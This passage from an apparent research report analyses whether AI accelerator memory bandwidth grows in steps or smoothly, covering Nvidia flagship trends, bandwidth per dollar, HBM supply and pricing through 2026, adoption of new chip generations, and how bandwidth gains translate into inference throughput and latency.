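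The smoothest published trends leave out tensor cores. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds growth of 36% a year in 16-bit speed and treats tensor cores and special AI formats as additional gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues put tensor cores and general-purpose units in one series, because they share space on the same chip, and find growth of 62% a year. Combining them suits AI better, since AI programs do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, but the generational steps then reappear in the trend.

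Epoch AI's 2023 survey shows that a trend in 32-bit performance alone can miss large gains from shorter number formats. On average, chips did about 8 times as many 16-bit tensor operations as ordinary 32-bit ones, and about 18 times as many 4-bit operations. These gains equaled three to nine years of progress at the 32-bit trend's rate. The survey's best chip by 32-bit arithmetic per dollar was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar on 4-bit numbers.

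Shorter number formats can also make growth look faster than it was. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing in eight years, a pattern known as Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200. The B200 figure also assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Correcting for the shorter numbers removes a factor of four, and counting every operation removes another factor of two, leaving a gain of about 130 times. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that formats can keep shrinking, so part of the past growth is a one-time gain.

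Shorter number formats also help memory, because cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 lets the same bandwidth deliver four times as many weights per second. Comparing bandwidth in GB/s with operations per second in ever-shorter formats therefore overstates how far memory has fallen behind compute. Multiplying operations per second by bit width gives a fairer comparison.

### Arithmetic speed on Nvidia's flagships

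The same residual and concentration tests work on the arithmetic speed of the 15 Nvidia flagships from the C2050 to Rubin. The table below lists peak 16-bit speeds. Chips before the P100 had no 16-bit hardware, so the table uses their 32-bit speeds, as in the paper by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The two right-hand columns show each chip's speed and bandwidth as multiples of their fitted trend values.

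| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to its line | Bandwidth relative to its line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2050 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| M2090 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| K20X | 3.95 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| K40 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| M40 | 6.84 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| P100 | 21.2 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| V100 | 125 | 2.82 | 1.05 |
| V100S | 130 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| A100 40GB | 312 | 1.64 | 0.83 |
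| A100 80GB | 312 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| H100 | 990 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| H200 | 990 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 0.76 | 1.76 |

The V100 is further from the trend line for 16-bit speed than any chip is from the trend line for bandwidth. The M40 is below both lines. Rubin is far ahead in bandwidth but 24% below the line for 16-bit speed, because Nvidia focused much of the speed improvement on 4-bit arithmetic.

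The next table adds speed multiplied by bit width, which includes that gain for Rubin. The typical distance is the factor by which a chip usually lies above or below its line. The last two columns give the share of all doublings that came in the largest steps and, in brackets, the share that steady growth would have produced on the same release dates.

| Series | Growth per year | Typical distance from line | Distance in years of growth | Share in two largest steps | Share in four largest steps |
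| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth | 33% | 1.33× | 1.0 | 37% (29%) | 58% (52%) |
| 16-bit speed | 70% | 1.60× | 0.9 | 35% (29%) | 62% (54%) |
| Speed × bit width | 65% | 1.49× | 0.8 | 35% (29%) | 59% (54%) |

Arithmetic speed is about as uneven as bandwidth under the concentration test. Under the residual test, a chip's arithmetic speed usually deviates from its trend by a larger factor than its bandwidth does, but speed grows about twice as fast, so its deviation is slightly smaller when measured in years. The factor matters more to a buyer who needs a certain speed in a particular year, while the number of years matters more to a forecaster who wants to know when chips will reach that speed.

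Like memory bandwidth, arithmetic speed shows no discontinuity under AI Impacts' test, which requires a chip to be at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The V100 was 2.3 years ahead in 16-bit speed, the same as Rubin in bandwidth. Counting 32-bit operations on the fastest units puts the A100 7.2 years ahead, slightly more than the P100's 6.9 years in bandwidth.

### Dividing by price

Price could smooth these steps if Nvidia charged more for each faster chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues report how well a straight line fits the logarithm of each series, measured by R², for the top chip of each year. They also give the growth rates, so one can convert each R² into an approximate typical distance from the line.

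| Series, top chip of each year | Growth per year | R² | Typical distance from line | Distance in years of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 0.98 | 1.2× | 0.8 |
| 16-bit speed | 69% | 0.98 | 1.5× | 0.8 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | about 37% | 0.93 | 1.6× | 1.5 |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 6% | 0.49 | 1.4× | 5.6 |

On these figures, compute per dollar is more uneven than bandwidth, both as a factor and in years. Dividing by price lowered the compute series' growth rate by almost half but did not smooth it. The distances stayed about as large as before, partly because the prices are uncertain.

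Bandwidth per dollar typically falls closer to its trend line than compute per dollar does. Its R² is low because it has changed so little in 18 years that ordinary scatter accounts for half of the variation, so the low R² does not by itself indicate extreme jumps.

Epoch AI's prices allow a second test on five of the flagships. In its analysis, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in 2025 dollars, and its quarterly table implies a price for the Blackwell chips. The GB200 and GB300 contain the B200 and B300, respectively. The A100's price is the $15,000 listed in the hardware database, plus about 25% for inflation since 2020.

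| Chip | Price (2025 dollars) | Compute per dollar (P100 = 1) | Bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) | Bandwidth per dollar (P100 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P100 | 7,700 | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| A100 40GB | 18,900 | 7 | 82 | 0.9 |
| H100 | 32,500 | 13 | 103 | 1.1 |
| GB200 | 38,000 | 28 | 210 | 2.2 |
| GB300 | 42,500 | 37 | 188 | 2.0 |

Across these five chips, compute per dollar grew by 46% a year, and chips typically fell a factor of 1.2 from the trend line, or about half a year of growth. The typical distance for bandwidth was about the same, but bandwidth grew more slowly, so that distance equals 0.7 years of growth. Compute per dollar is therefore slightly smoother than bandwidth here, unlike in the yearly data. But the list omits the V100, so the largest step in arithmetic performance falls within the four-year gap between the P100 and the A100 and can't be seen separately. The concentration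 test adds little with so few chips. Two of the four steps accounted for 75% of the growth in compute per dollar, compared with 70% under steady growth.

The prices are too uncertain to show whether compute per dollar has grown smoothly or in steps. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table implies about $12,000 for the A100 in 2023, while its hardware database lists $15,000 at release. That 25% difference is larger than the typical distance from the trend line.

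### Bandwidth per dollar

The GB300 has about 11 times the P100's bandwidth and about 200 times its compute, for 5.5 times the price. A dollar therefore bought twice as much bandwidth in 2025 as in 2016, but 37 times as much compute. Bandwidth per dollar grew about 8% a year, close to the 5% to 8% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find across different groups of Nvidia GPUs.

Almost none of that gain came before 2024. From the P100 to the H100, bandwidth rose 4.6-fold and the price rose 4.2-fold, so bandwidth per dollar was nearly flat for more than six years. It then doubled with the GB200, which had 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth at a price only 17% higher. The GB300 offered slightly less bandwidth per dollar because Nvidia added memory capacity and 4-bit arithmetic but no bandwidth.

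By AI Impacts' method, the GB200 is about 55 years ahead of the earlier trend in bandwidth per dollar. This would easily pass the threshold for a substantial discontinuity, but it mostly reflects how slow the earlier trend was. The calculation divides by a growth rate close to zero, so small changes in price greatly change the result. If the H100 had cost 10% less, the GB200 would be only 19 years ahead.

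The H200 also makes the Blackwell step look less sudden. Epoch AI combines H100 and H200 sales and applies the H100's price to both. If buyers really paid $26,000 for an H200 in 2025, they got 185 MB/s per dollar, almost as much as with a GB300. Blackwell would then have offered little more bandwidth per dollar, even though compute per dollar more than doubled.

Nvidia's H20 had the lowest compute per dollar of these Nvidia chips but the highest bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia designed it mainly for export to China, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the main US limits on chip exports applied to arithmetic and did not take memory bandwidth into account. In Epoch AI's table, the H20 provides about a third of an H100's compute per dollar. Those figures imply a price of about $12,000, so the chip's 4 TB/s of bandwidth works out to about 330 MB/s per dollar, 2.6 times the H100's value at its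 2025 price.

### Slow growth and uneven growth

Bandwidth has grown more slowly than compute, but on Nvidia's flagships steps account for similar shares of the growth in both. Compute on these chips, counted as speed multiplied by bit width, has grown 65% a year, and bandwidth has grown 33%. Higher prices offset most of the growth in bandwidth but only part of the growth in compute. Memory is also a large part of an accelerator's manufacturing cost, so adding bandwidth tends to raise that cost.

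Ignoring how slowly bandwidth per dollar grows leads to much larger forecasting errors than ignoring the steps. A 2016 forecast that assumed bandwidth per dollar would grow as fast as compute per dollar would have been about 18 times too high by 2025, and the error would have kept growing. A forecast that used the correct rate, a doubling in a little over nine years, and ignored every step would have been wrong by a factor of no more than 1.6 for any of the five chips. It would have been too high for the A100 and H100 and slightly too low for the GB200.

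## How adoption and supply reshape the steps

Record memory bandwidth jumps the day a faster chip ships, but the chips customers own change only as fast as the maker can build the new model and customers can buy it. Across all chips sold, the step becomes a period of faster growth, and its length depends on sales and on the supply of parts, especially memory.

### A 2.5-fold step spread over six quarters

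Suppose a maker replaces its chip with one that has 2.5 times the bandwidth, and the new chip rises to 100% of unit sales over six quarters. The maker sells 20% more chips each quarter and had done so for years before the launch, so its total sales to date are six times its latest quarterly sales. The table gives bandwidth as a multiple of the old chip's.

| Quarter | New chip's share of sales | Best chip | Average chip sold that quarter | Average of all chips sold so far | Growth of total bandwidth in the quarter |
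| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 23% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 27% |
| 3 | 45% | 2.5 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 31% |
| 4 | 65% | 2.5 | 1.98 | 1.31 | 33% |
| 5 | 85% | 2.5 | 2.28 | 1.47 | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 2.5 | 2.50 | 1.65 | 34% |

The average bandwidth of chips sold in a quarter is (1 + 1.5s) times the old chip's bandwidth, where s is the new chip's share of that quarter's sales. This average never rises by more than 22% in one quarter. The average across all chips sold so far rises later and more slowly because it still includes the old chips. It is 1.65 times the old chip's bandwidth when the old chip goes off sale, and takes ten more quarters to reach 2.36 times.

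Total bandwidth would grow by 20% a quarter without the new chip. The new chip raises that rate to 35%, after which it drifts back towards 20%. On a logarithmic chart, the 2.5-fold jump looks like a gentle bend lasting several years.

Nvidia's actual chips turn over at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a generation falls below half of the total about four years after its introduction.

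### Total bandwidth shipped since 2022

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has been growing 4.1-fold a year. It takes each chip's bandwidth from its datasheet. When a chip comes in several versions, Epoch AI uses the most popular one, or an average if it can't tell which sold best. Varying these choices gives a total of 68 to 75 million TB/s and growth of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

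Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the H200's share of these sales followed a logistic curve, the S shape typical of a production ramp:

H200 share at time t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the switch, k sets its speed, and L is the share at which the curve levels off. Epoch AI draws many random combinations of these three values and gives more weight to those that match six pieces of public evidence. Four are estimated H200 shares of about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, then 25%, 55% and 85% in the next three quarters. The other two are totals of about 2 million H200s produced and about 4 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025.

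The estimated shares are less certain than they look. For the third quarter of 2024, the market research firm TrendForce had said only that the H200's share remained limited, and Epoch AI turned that into 25%. Epoch AI also assumed the smooth shape of the curve, so it isn't evidence that customers switched smoothly. The shares are still roughly consistent with the production and stock figures. Applying the four shares to Epoch AI's unit sales, and holding the last one at 85%, gives about 1.2 million H200s shipped by October 2025. Production of 2 million, less the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly still had in stock, implies 1.3 million.

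The 70 million TB/s total also leaves out Cerebras and Groq, which matters more for bandwidth than it would for arithmetic performance. About 3,300 of Cerebras's CS-3 systems, at 21,000 TB/s each, would equal the total. The bandwidth figures for Huawei's and Amazon's chips are estimates, and the total includes chips that have since failed.

By the same method, Nvidia's sales up to October 2025 come to about 45 million TB/s. Since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of AI compute, the 70 million figure probably covers the period up to around the end of 2025, before Rubin.

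### How quickly Blackwell took over

Epoch AI also publishes estimated unit sales by chip and quarter, inferred from company revenue and analyst reports. The table below uses these estimates and the H200 shares above to show Nvidia's move from Hopper (the H100 and H200 generation) to Blackwell. It excludes the versions Nvidia made for China.

| Quarter | Hopper chips sold | Blackwell chips sold | Blackwell's share | Average bandwidth (TB/s) | Rise over previous quarter |
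| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 Q1 | 551,000 | 0 | 0% | 3.35 | |
| 2024 Q2 | 649,000 | 0 | 0% | 3.42 | 2% |
| 2024 Q3 | 791,000 | 0 | 0% | 3.71 | 8% |
| 2024 Q4 | 681,000 | 201,000 | 23% | 5.03 | 35% |
| 2025 Q1 | 329,000 | 521,000 | 61% | 6.68 | 33% |
| 2025 Q2 | 228,000 | 651,000 | 74% | 7.12 | 7% |
| 2025 Q3 | 127,000 | 888,000 | 88% | 7.57 | 6% |

The average memory bandwidth of Nvidia chips sold rose 2.3-fold over six quarters, and 72% of that growth, on a log scale, came in just two quarters. The shift in sales to Blackwell spread that generation's step in bandwidth over about half a year. This shift also produced the 2025 jump in compute per dollar across all spending.

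Chipmakers change generations at different times, which smooths the industry total. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined compute of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Compute per TPU therefore rose by about 21% that quarter, while Nvidia was still selling mostly Blackwell chips.

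### Bandwidth and compute shipped

In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI found that total AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth, because Epoch AI fitted the compute figure to the chips sold in each quarter and describes the bandwidth figure as the growth of a running total. The difference between the two therefore doesn't establish that memory has been catching up with compute.

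A running total that starts from zero grows faster than the sales it adds up. If quarterly sales grew exactly 3.3-fold a year from the start of 2022, a line fitted to their running total over 16 quarters would show growth of about 4.2-fold a year. Counting cumulative instead of quarterly sales could therefore explain the whole gap. Epoch AI has also estimated that the global stock of AI compute tripled in a year, faster than recent growth in quarterly sales.

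The table below compares the memory bandwidth and peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity that Nvidia sold each quarter. Both are calculated from unit sales of all its AI chips, including those for China.

| Period | Units | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 Q4 to 2023 Q4 | 2.7× | 5.8× | 3.9× |
| 2024 Q1 to 2025 Q3, per year | 1.3× | 2.6× | 2.2× |

Bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic in both periods. Part of the gap in the later period comes from falling sales of the bandwidth-heavy H20, which dropped from 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third. Excluding the H20, bandwidth and arithmetic each grew about 2.6-fold a year. The table covers only Nvidia, and other makers' chips might change the comparison.

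In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold per quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The 3.3-fold figure was an average that included the 2023 surge. The compute Nvidia sold grew 5.8-fold that year, combining a 2.7-fold gain from selling more chips with a 2.2-fold gain from the switch from the A100 to the H100. The H100 had about three times the A100's 8-bit speed but 1.6 times its bandwidth, so bandwidth grew less than compute during the surge.

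Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales when its quarter ended in July 2026. Growth rates tend to look low when measured just before a new generation ships and high when measured a year later.

### Memory as the scarce part

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM by value and over 90% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Phone and computer makers buy most of those dies, so AI companies could get more by outbidding them. AI companies could not do the same for HBM, because AI chips already used nearly all of it.

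The HBM share is based on estimates of supply and demand. For supply, Epoch AI took Micron's figures for the size of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and shifted them by eight weeks because chip makers use the memory at least that long before a chip ships. This gives about $31.6 billion. For demand, it multiplied chip sales by memory per chip and an assumed price. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) puts the four companies' HBM spending in 2025 at about $32 billion, which would be the entire market. The exact percentage is uncertain, but there was clearly little HBM left over.

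According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. Its packaging capacity rose from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later. HBM then became the limit, as Nvidia and Google moved to chips with more memory. China had been a major buyer of HBM, and Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls. These stacks cost about $200 each, so most were probably older types that Blackwell could not have used.

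Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. If every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, memory's share could be anywhere from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but errors that extreme in every component at once are unlikely. Spending on all components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

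### HBM prices and supply in late 2026

HBM prices rose in 2026, but ordinary memory prices rose faster. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) explains that suppliers usually sell HBM on longer contracts, which delays price changes. Makers build both kinds of memory from DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, on the same production lines. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, so makers had less reason to favour HBM unless its price went up.

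The large price increase is expected in 2027. In July, Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that prices could more than double. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, gives TrendForce's September forecast of a 121% rise in the average price. Part of that rise comes from buyers moving to HBM4, which costs more. According to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌* (2026), TrendForce expects the price of HBM4 to rise from $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027.

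These prices decide whether HBM4 makes bandwidth cheaper. The B300 and Rubin both carry 288 GB, or 2,304 gigabits.

| Chip and price per gigabit | Cost of the HBM | Cost per TB/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B300, HBM3e at $1.50 | $3,460 | $430 |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $2.05 (2026) | $4,720 | $250 |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $3.00 (2027, low) | $6,910 | $360 |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $5.50 (2027, high) | $12,670 | $660 |

At 2026 prices, a TB/s of memory bandwidth costs about 43% less on Rubin than on the B300. At the top of the 2027 price range, a TB/s on Rubin would cost about 50% more than it did on the B300 in 2026. Samsung has reportedly asked for $4 to $5 per gigabit for 2027, but that is only an asking price.

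TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory of all kinds, including ordinary DRAM and flash storage, will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 50% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the expansion these companies are planning, so the 68% may be too high.

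The most recent evidence on supply comes from SK hynix's results for the third quarter of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company described its output as "effectively sold out" through 2029, including volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company benefits when customers believe this, but the price forecasts for 2027 are consistent with it.

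권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, report that SK hynix's HBM4 yield was above plan and that the company had already settled its 2027 HBM volumes and prices. They also report that it expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3e in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its new M15X plant should reach full capacity by the end of the year.

### When scarcity smooths a step and when it causes one

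A shortage makes a step more gradual when the scarce part goes only into the new chip. The maker launches on time but can build few of them, so customers keep buying the old model. The Blackwell delay in 2024 had this effect, because Nvidia sold H200s in the meantime and average bandwidth began to rise before Blackwell arrived in volume.

A designer can also make the step itself smaller, as Nvidia may have done with Rubin. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) relays media reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's bandwidth to ease pressure on HBM4 supply. If those reports are right, tight supply made the largest step in a decade 13% smaller.

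Scarcity makes a step sharper when the old and new chips compete for the same part and the new chip gets more bandwidth out of it. Each of the eight stacks on a B200 or B300 delivers 1 TB/s, and each of Rubin's delivers 2.4 TB/s. If the number of stacks can't grow, total bandwidth can rise only by moving stacks to Rubin, and moving them all raises bandwidth sold per quarter 2.4-fold before it levels off. In the worked example, bandwidth sold per quarter rose 7.5-fold over the six quarters, but the new chip contributed only a factor of 2.5, so rapid growth in unit sales hid much of the step.

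Unit growth will probably hide less of the step in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM's share of the three makers' DRAM wafers to rise from 23% to almost 30%. If total wafer output barely changes, HBM would get about 30% more wafers, whereas compute sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Denser memory dies will add some capacity, but HBM4 takes more production effort per bit than older types.

Makers can also stretch a fixed supply of memory dies by using eight layers per stack instead of twelve. The same dies then fill 50% more stacks, each with its full bandwidth. Total bandwidth could therefore rise by up to half with no change in total capacity, if the processors and packaging are available. 董 reports that SK hynix's managers described the change as a way for customers to build more accelerators from limited HBM. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte,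 because each still needs its own base die. With a third less memory, each stack would still be 20% to 27% cheaper, and so would each unit of bandwidth.

This could raise total bandwidth without a new chip on the record line. It would also reduce the memory in each accelerator, so operators would need more accelerators to hold a large model.

Supply can jump when a limit lifts, as happened with packaging in 2025. New memory plants could have a similar effect later in the decade, although SK hynix plans to finish its buildings early and open the clean rooms in stages, according to demand. Processor dies may become the next limit, because Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI chips will take a larger share of that capacity.

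Rubin's first full quarters will show how much supply limits adoption. The platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, about 17% of Nvidia's revenue, while Blackwell made up 23% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips sold in its first quarter. If Rubin then rose to 61% of sales, as Blackwell did, the average Nvidia flagship sold in the quarter ending in January 2027 would have about 15 TB/s of bandwidth, almost twice that of a B300.

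## How much of a bandwidth step reaches AI output

A chip with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth may produce no more text than before, 2.4 times as much, or, in some tests, many times as much. The gain depends on how many operations the program does for each byte it reads from memory, how many users share the chip, and how fast each of them needs the answer.

### Operations per byte

In the roofline model, a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte of memory traffic, determines whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits its speed. Each second, a B200 can do 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes, so bandwidth limits programs that do fewer than about 312 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits those that do more.

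Suppose a B200 runs a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which fill 140 GB of its 192 GB. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time for one pass through such a model on one chip, for texts short enough that only the weights matter:

time per pass = max(bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth, 2 × number of weights × tokens processed ÷ FLOP/s)

| Work in one pass | Bytes read | Operations | Operations per byte | Time to read | Time to calculate |
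| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode, one user | 140 GB | 0.14 trillion | 1 | 17.5 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Decode, 32 users | 140 GB | 4.5 trillion | 32 | 17.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Prefill, one 2,000-token prompt | 140 GB | 280 trillion | 2,000 | 17.5 ms | 112 ms |

In decode, the model can't start a token until it has finished the previous one, so one user gets at most 57 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. In prefill, the whole prompt is known in advance, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all 2,000 tokens.

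Training resembles prefill because the model processes whole texts at once and uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Training also writes and rereads many intermediate results, which lowers the amount of computation per byte moved, but usually not enough to make memory bandwidth the limit. More bandwidth therefore speeds up most training much less than it speeds up writing answers.

Serving more users at once increases the arithmetic done per byte read during decode. In Erdil's formula, reading and arithmetic take equally long for the 70-billion-weight model at about 312 users. Adding users beyond that slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper. In practice the chip would run out of memory first. The model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, called the KV cache, and rereads it for every new token. The B200 has 52 GB left after the weights, or 167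 MB for each of 312 users. In a model designed like Llama 70B, that holds only about 500 tokens of text.

The cache also limits the intensity that batching can reach, because each user has a separate one. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, gives a cache size of 15.75 GB per user for Llama 405B with 64,000 tokens of text. The model does about 810 billion operations on its weights per token, so it would reach only about 51 operations per byte, plus some arithmetic on the cache itself, however many users were batched. For 32 users, the study gives 42 operations per byte for Llama 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. Its baseline chip, based on Blackwell, needs about 560 to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a version with HBM4 and 18 TB/s still needs 125. On these figures, decode would benefit from the whole HBM4 step and still be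 short of bandwidth.

### Workloads that mix both limits

Real requests include both a prompt and an answer. If bandwidth limits a share s of the running time, and bandwidth rises by a factor k, the whole job speeds up by:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

This has the form of Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole job runs when only part of it speeds up. For example, 32 users each send the 70-billion-weight model a 2,000-token prompt and receive a 1,000-token answer. On the B200, prefill takes 3.6 seconds and decode 17.5 seconds, so s is 0.83. Also counting the cache reads would raise s to about 0.85.

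| Share of time limited by bandwidth (s) | H100 to H200 (k = 1.43) | B300 to Rubin as shipped (k = 2.4) | B300 to Rubin as announced in January 2026 (k = 2.75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.10× | 1.21× | 1.24× |
| 0.5 | 1.18× | 1.41× | 1.47× |
| 0.8 | 1.32× | 1.88× | 2.04× |
| 0.95 | 1.40× | 2.24× | 2.53× |

With s = 0.8, a 2.75-fold bandwidth step roughly doubles output. Nvidia's later cut to Rubin's specification removed 13% of the bandwidth, but only about 8% of the output at this share. No bandwidth step could raise output more than fivefold, because the remaining fifth of the running time doesn't shrink. Each step also reduces the gain from the next. After a 2.4-fold step, bandwidth limits only about five eighths of the new running time, so a second step of the same size would raise output 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

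The formula assumes that prefill and decode take turns. Many operators now overlap them through chunked prefill, which uses arithmetic units that would sit idle during one group's decode to start on the next group's prompts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For a group of B users, the rack needs 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic, and the total time is the longer of the two. The next table applies these equations to the existing rack and to a hypothetical one with 2.4 times the bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed.

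| Users at once | Tokens per second, existing rack | Tokens per second, 2.4× bandwidth | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 109,000 | 261,000 | 2.4× |
| 300 | 294,000 | 667,000 | 2.3× |
| 600 | 513,000 | 667,000 | 1.3× |
| 900 | 667,000 | 667,000 | 1.0× |

An operator with 900 users on the rack gets no extra tokens from faster memory, but can serve smaller groups at the same cost per token. The faster rack reaches its maximum output with about 280 users instead of 869, and each user gets answers 3.1 times as fast.

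Real racks don't reach these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the GPUs achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With those percentages, bandwidth remains the limit up to about 4,500 users, which means faster memory would help many more workloads. But the 30% also includes the time GPUs spend sending data to each other, which faster memory would not shorten. The article is also inconsistent about the arithmetic needed for decode, which is 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in another. Using the lower figure would move the original crossover from 869 users to about 1,090.

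### The fastest answer for one user

To give one user the fastest possible answer, an operator can split the model across many chips, each of which reads only its own part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and this takes longer as the group grows. Erdil's model adds the two times together:

time per token = 2 × E × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)

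Here N is the number of chips, W the bytes of weights, B the bandwidth of one chip, and E the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time for one hop between chips. Adding chips shortens the second term and lengthens the first, so some number of chips is fastest regardless of cost. That number is (W ÷ (E × B))^(2/3), and the shortest possible time is:

3 × E^(2/3) × (W ÷ B)^(1/3) − 2 × E

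The last term is small for large models, so the speed for one user rises roughly with the cube root of bandwidth. A 2.4-fold step in bandwidth would raise that speed only 1.34-fold. The next table applies the full formula to the 70-billion-weight model, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop.

| Chip | Fastest group size | Tokens per second for one user |
| --- | --- | --- |
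| H100 | 26 | 236 |
| H200 | 20 | 272 |
| B200 | 14 | 333 |
| Rubin | 8 | 480 |

Rubin is 1.44 times as fast as the B200 on this measure, and the H200 is 1.15 times as fast as the H100. The rest of Rubin's gain reduces the number of chips needed, with eight Rubin chips replacing 14 B200s. The fastest GPU service for Llama 3 70B in 2024 ran at about 150 tokens per second, and Erdil judged that providers were within a factor of two of the modelled maximum.

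Davies and colleagues estimate that quadrupling bandwidth would make Llama 405B about three times as fast for one user, while a cube-root rule would give only 1.6 times. Erdil lets the operator choose a new group size for each chip, but Davies and colleagues allow at most 128 chips, fewer than the best number for a model that large. Reading from memory therefore still takes up much of the time, so more bandwidth helps more. Their estimate also depends on the delay in the links between chips. With the 1.5 microseconds per exchange they assume for large groups, quadrupling bandwidth works out to a gain of only about 1.8 times, so the threefold figure seems to require faster links. They conclude that delays much above one microsecond would make the extra bandwidth ineffective.

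At the fastest setting in Erdil's model, throughput, the total number of tokens a chip produces for all users, doesn't depend on bandwidth. The chip time per token is about 6 × number of weights ÷ FLOP/s. With more bandwidth, the operator can reach the same chip time per token while serving fewer users at a time. So if an operator has enough requests and enough memory to hold them, extra bandwidth makes each answer arrive faster, but the number of answers the chip can produce depends on FLOP/s.

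### Serving users at a required speed

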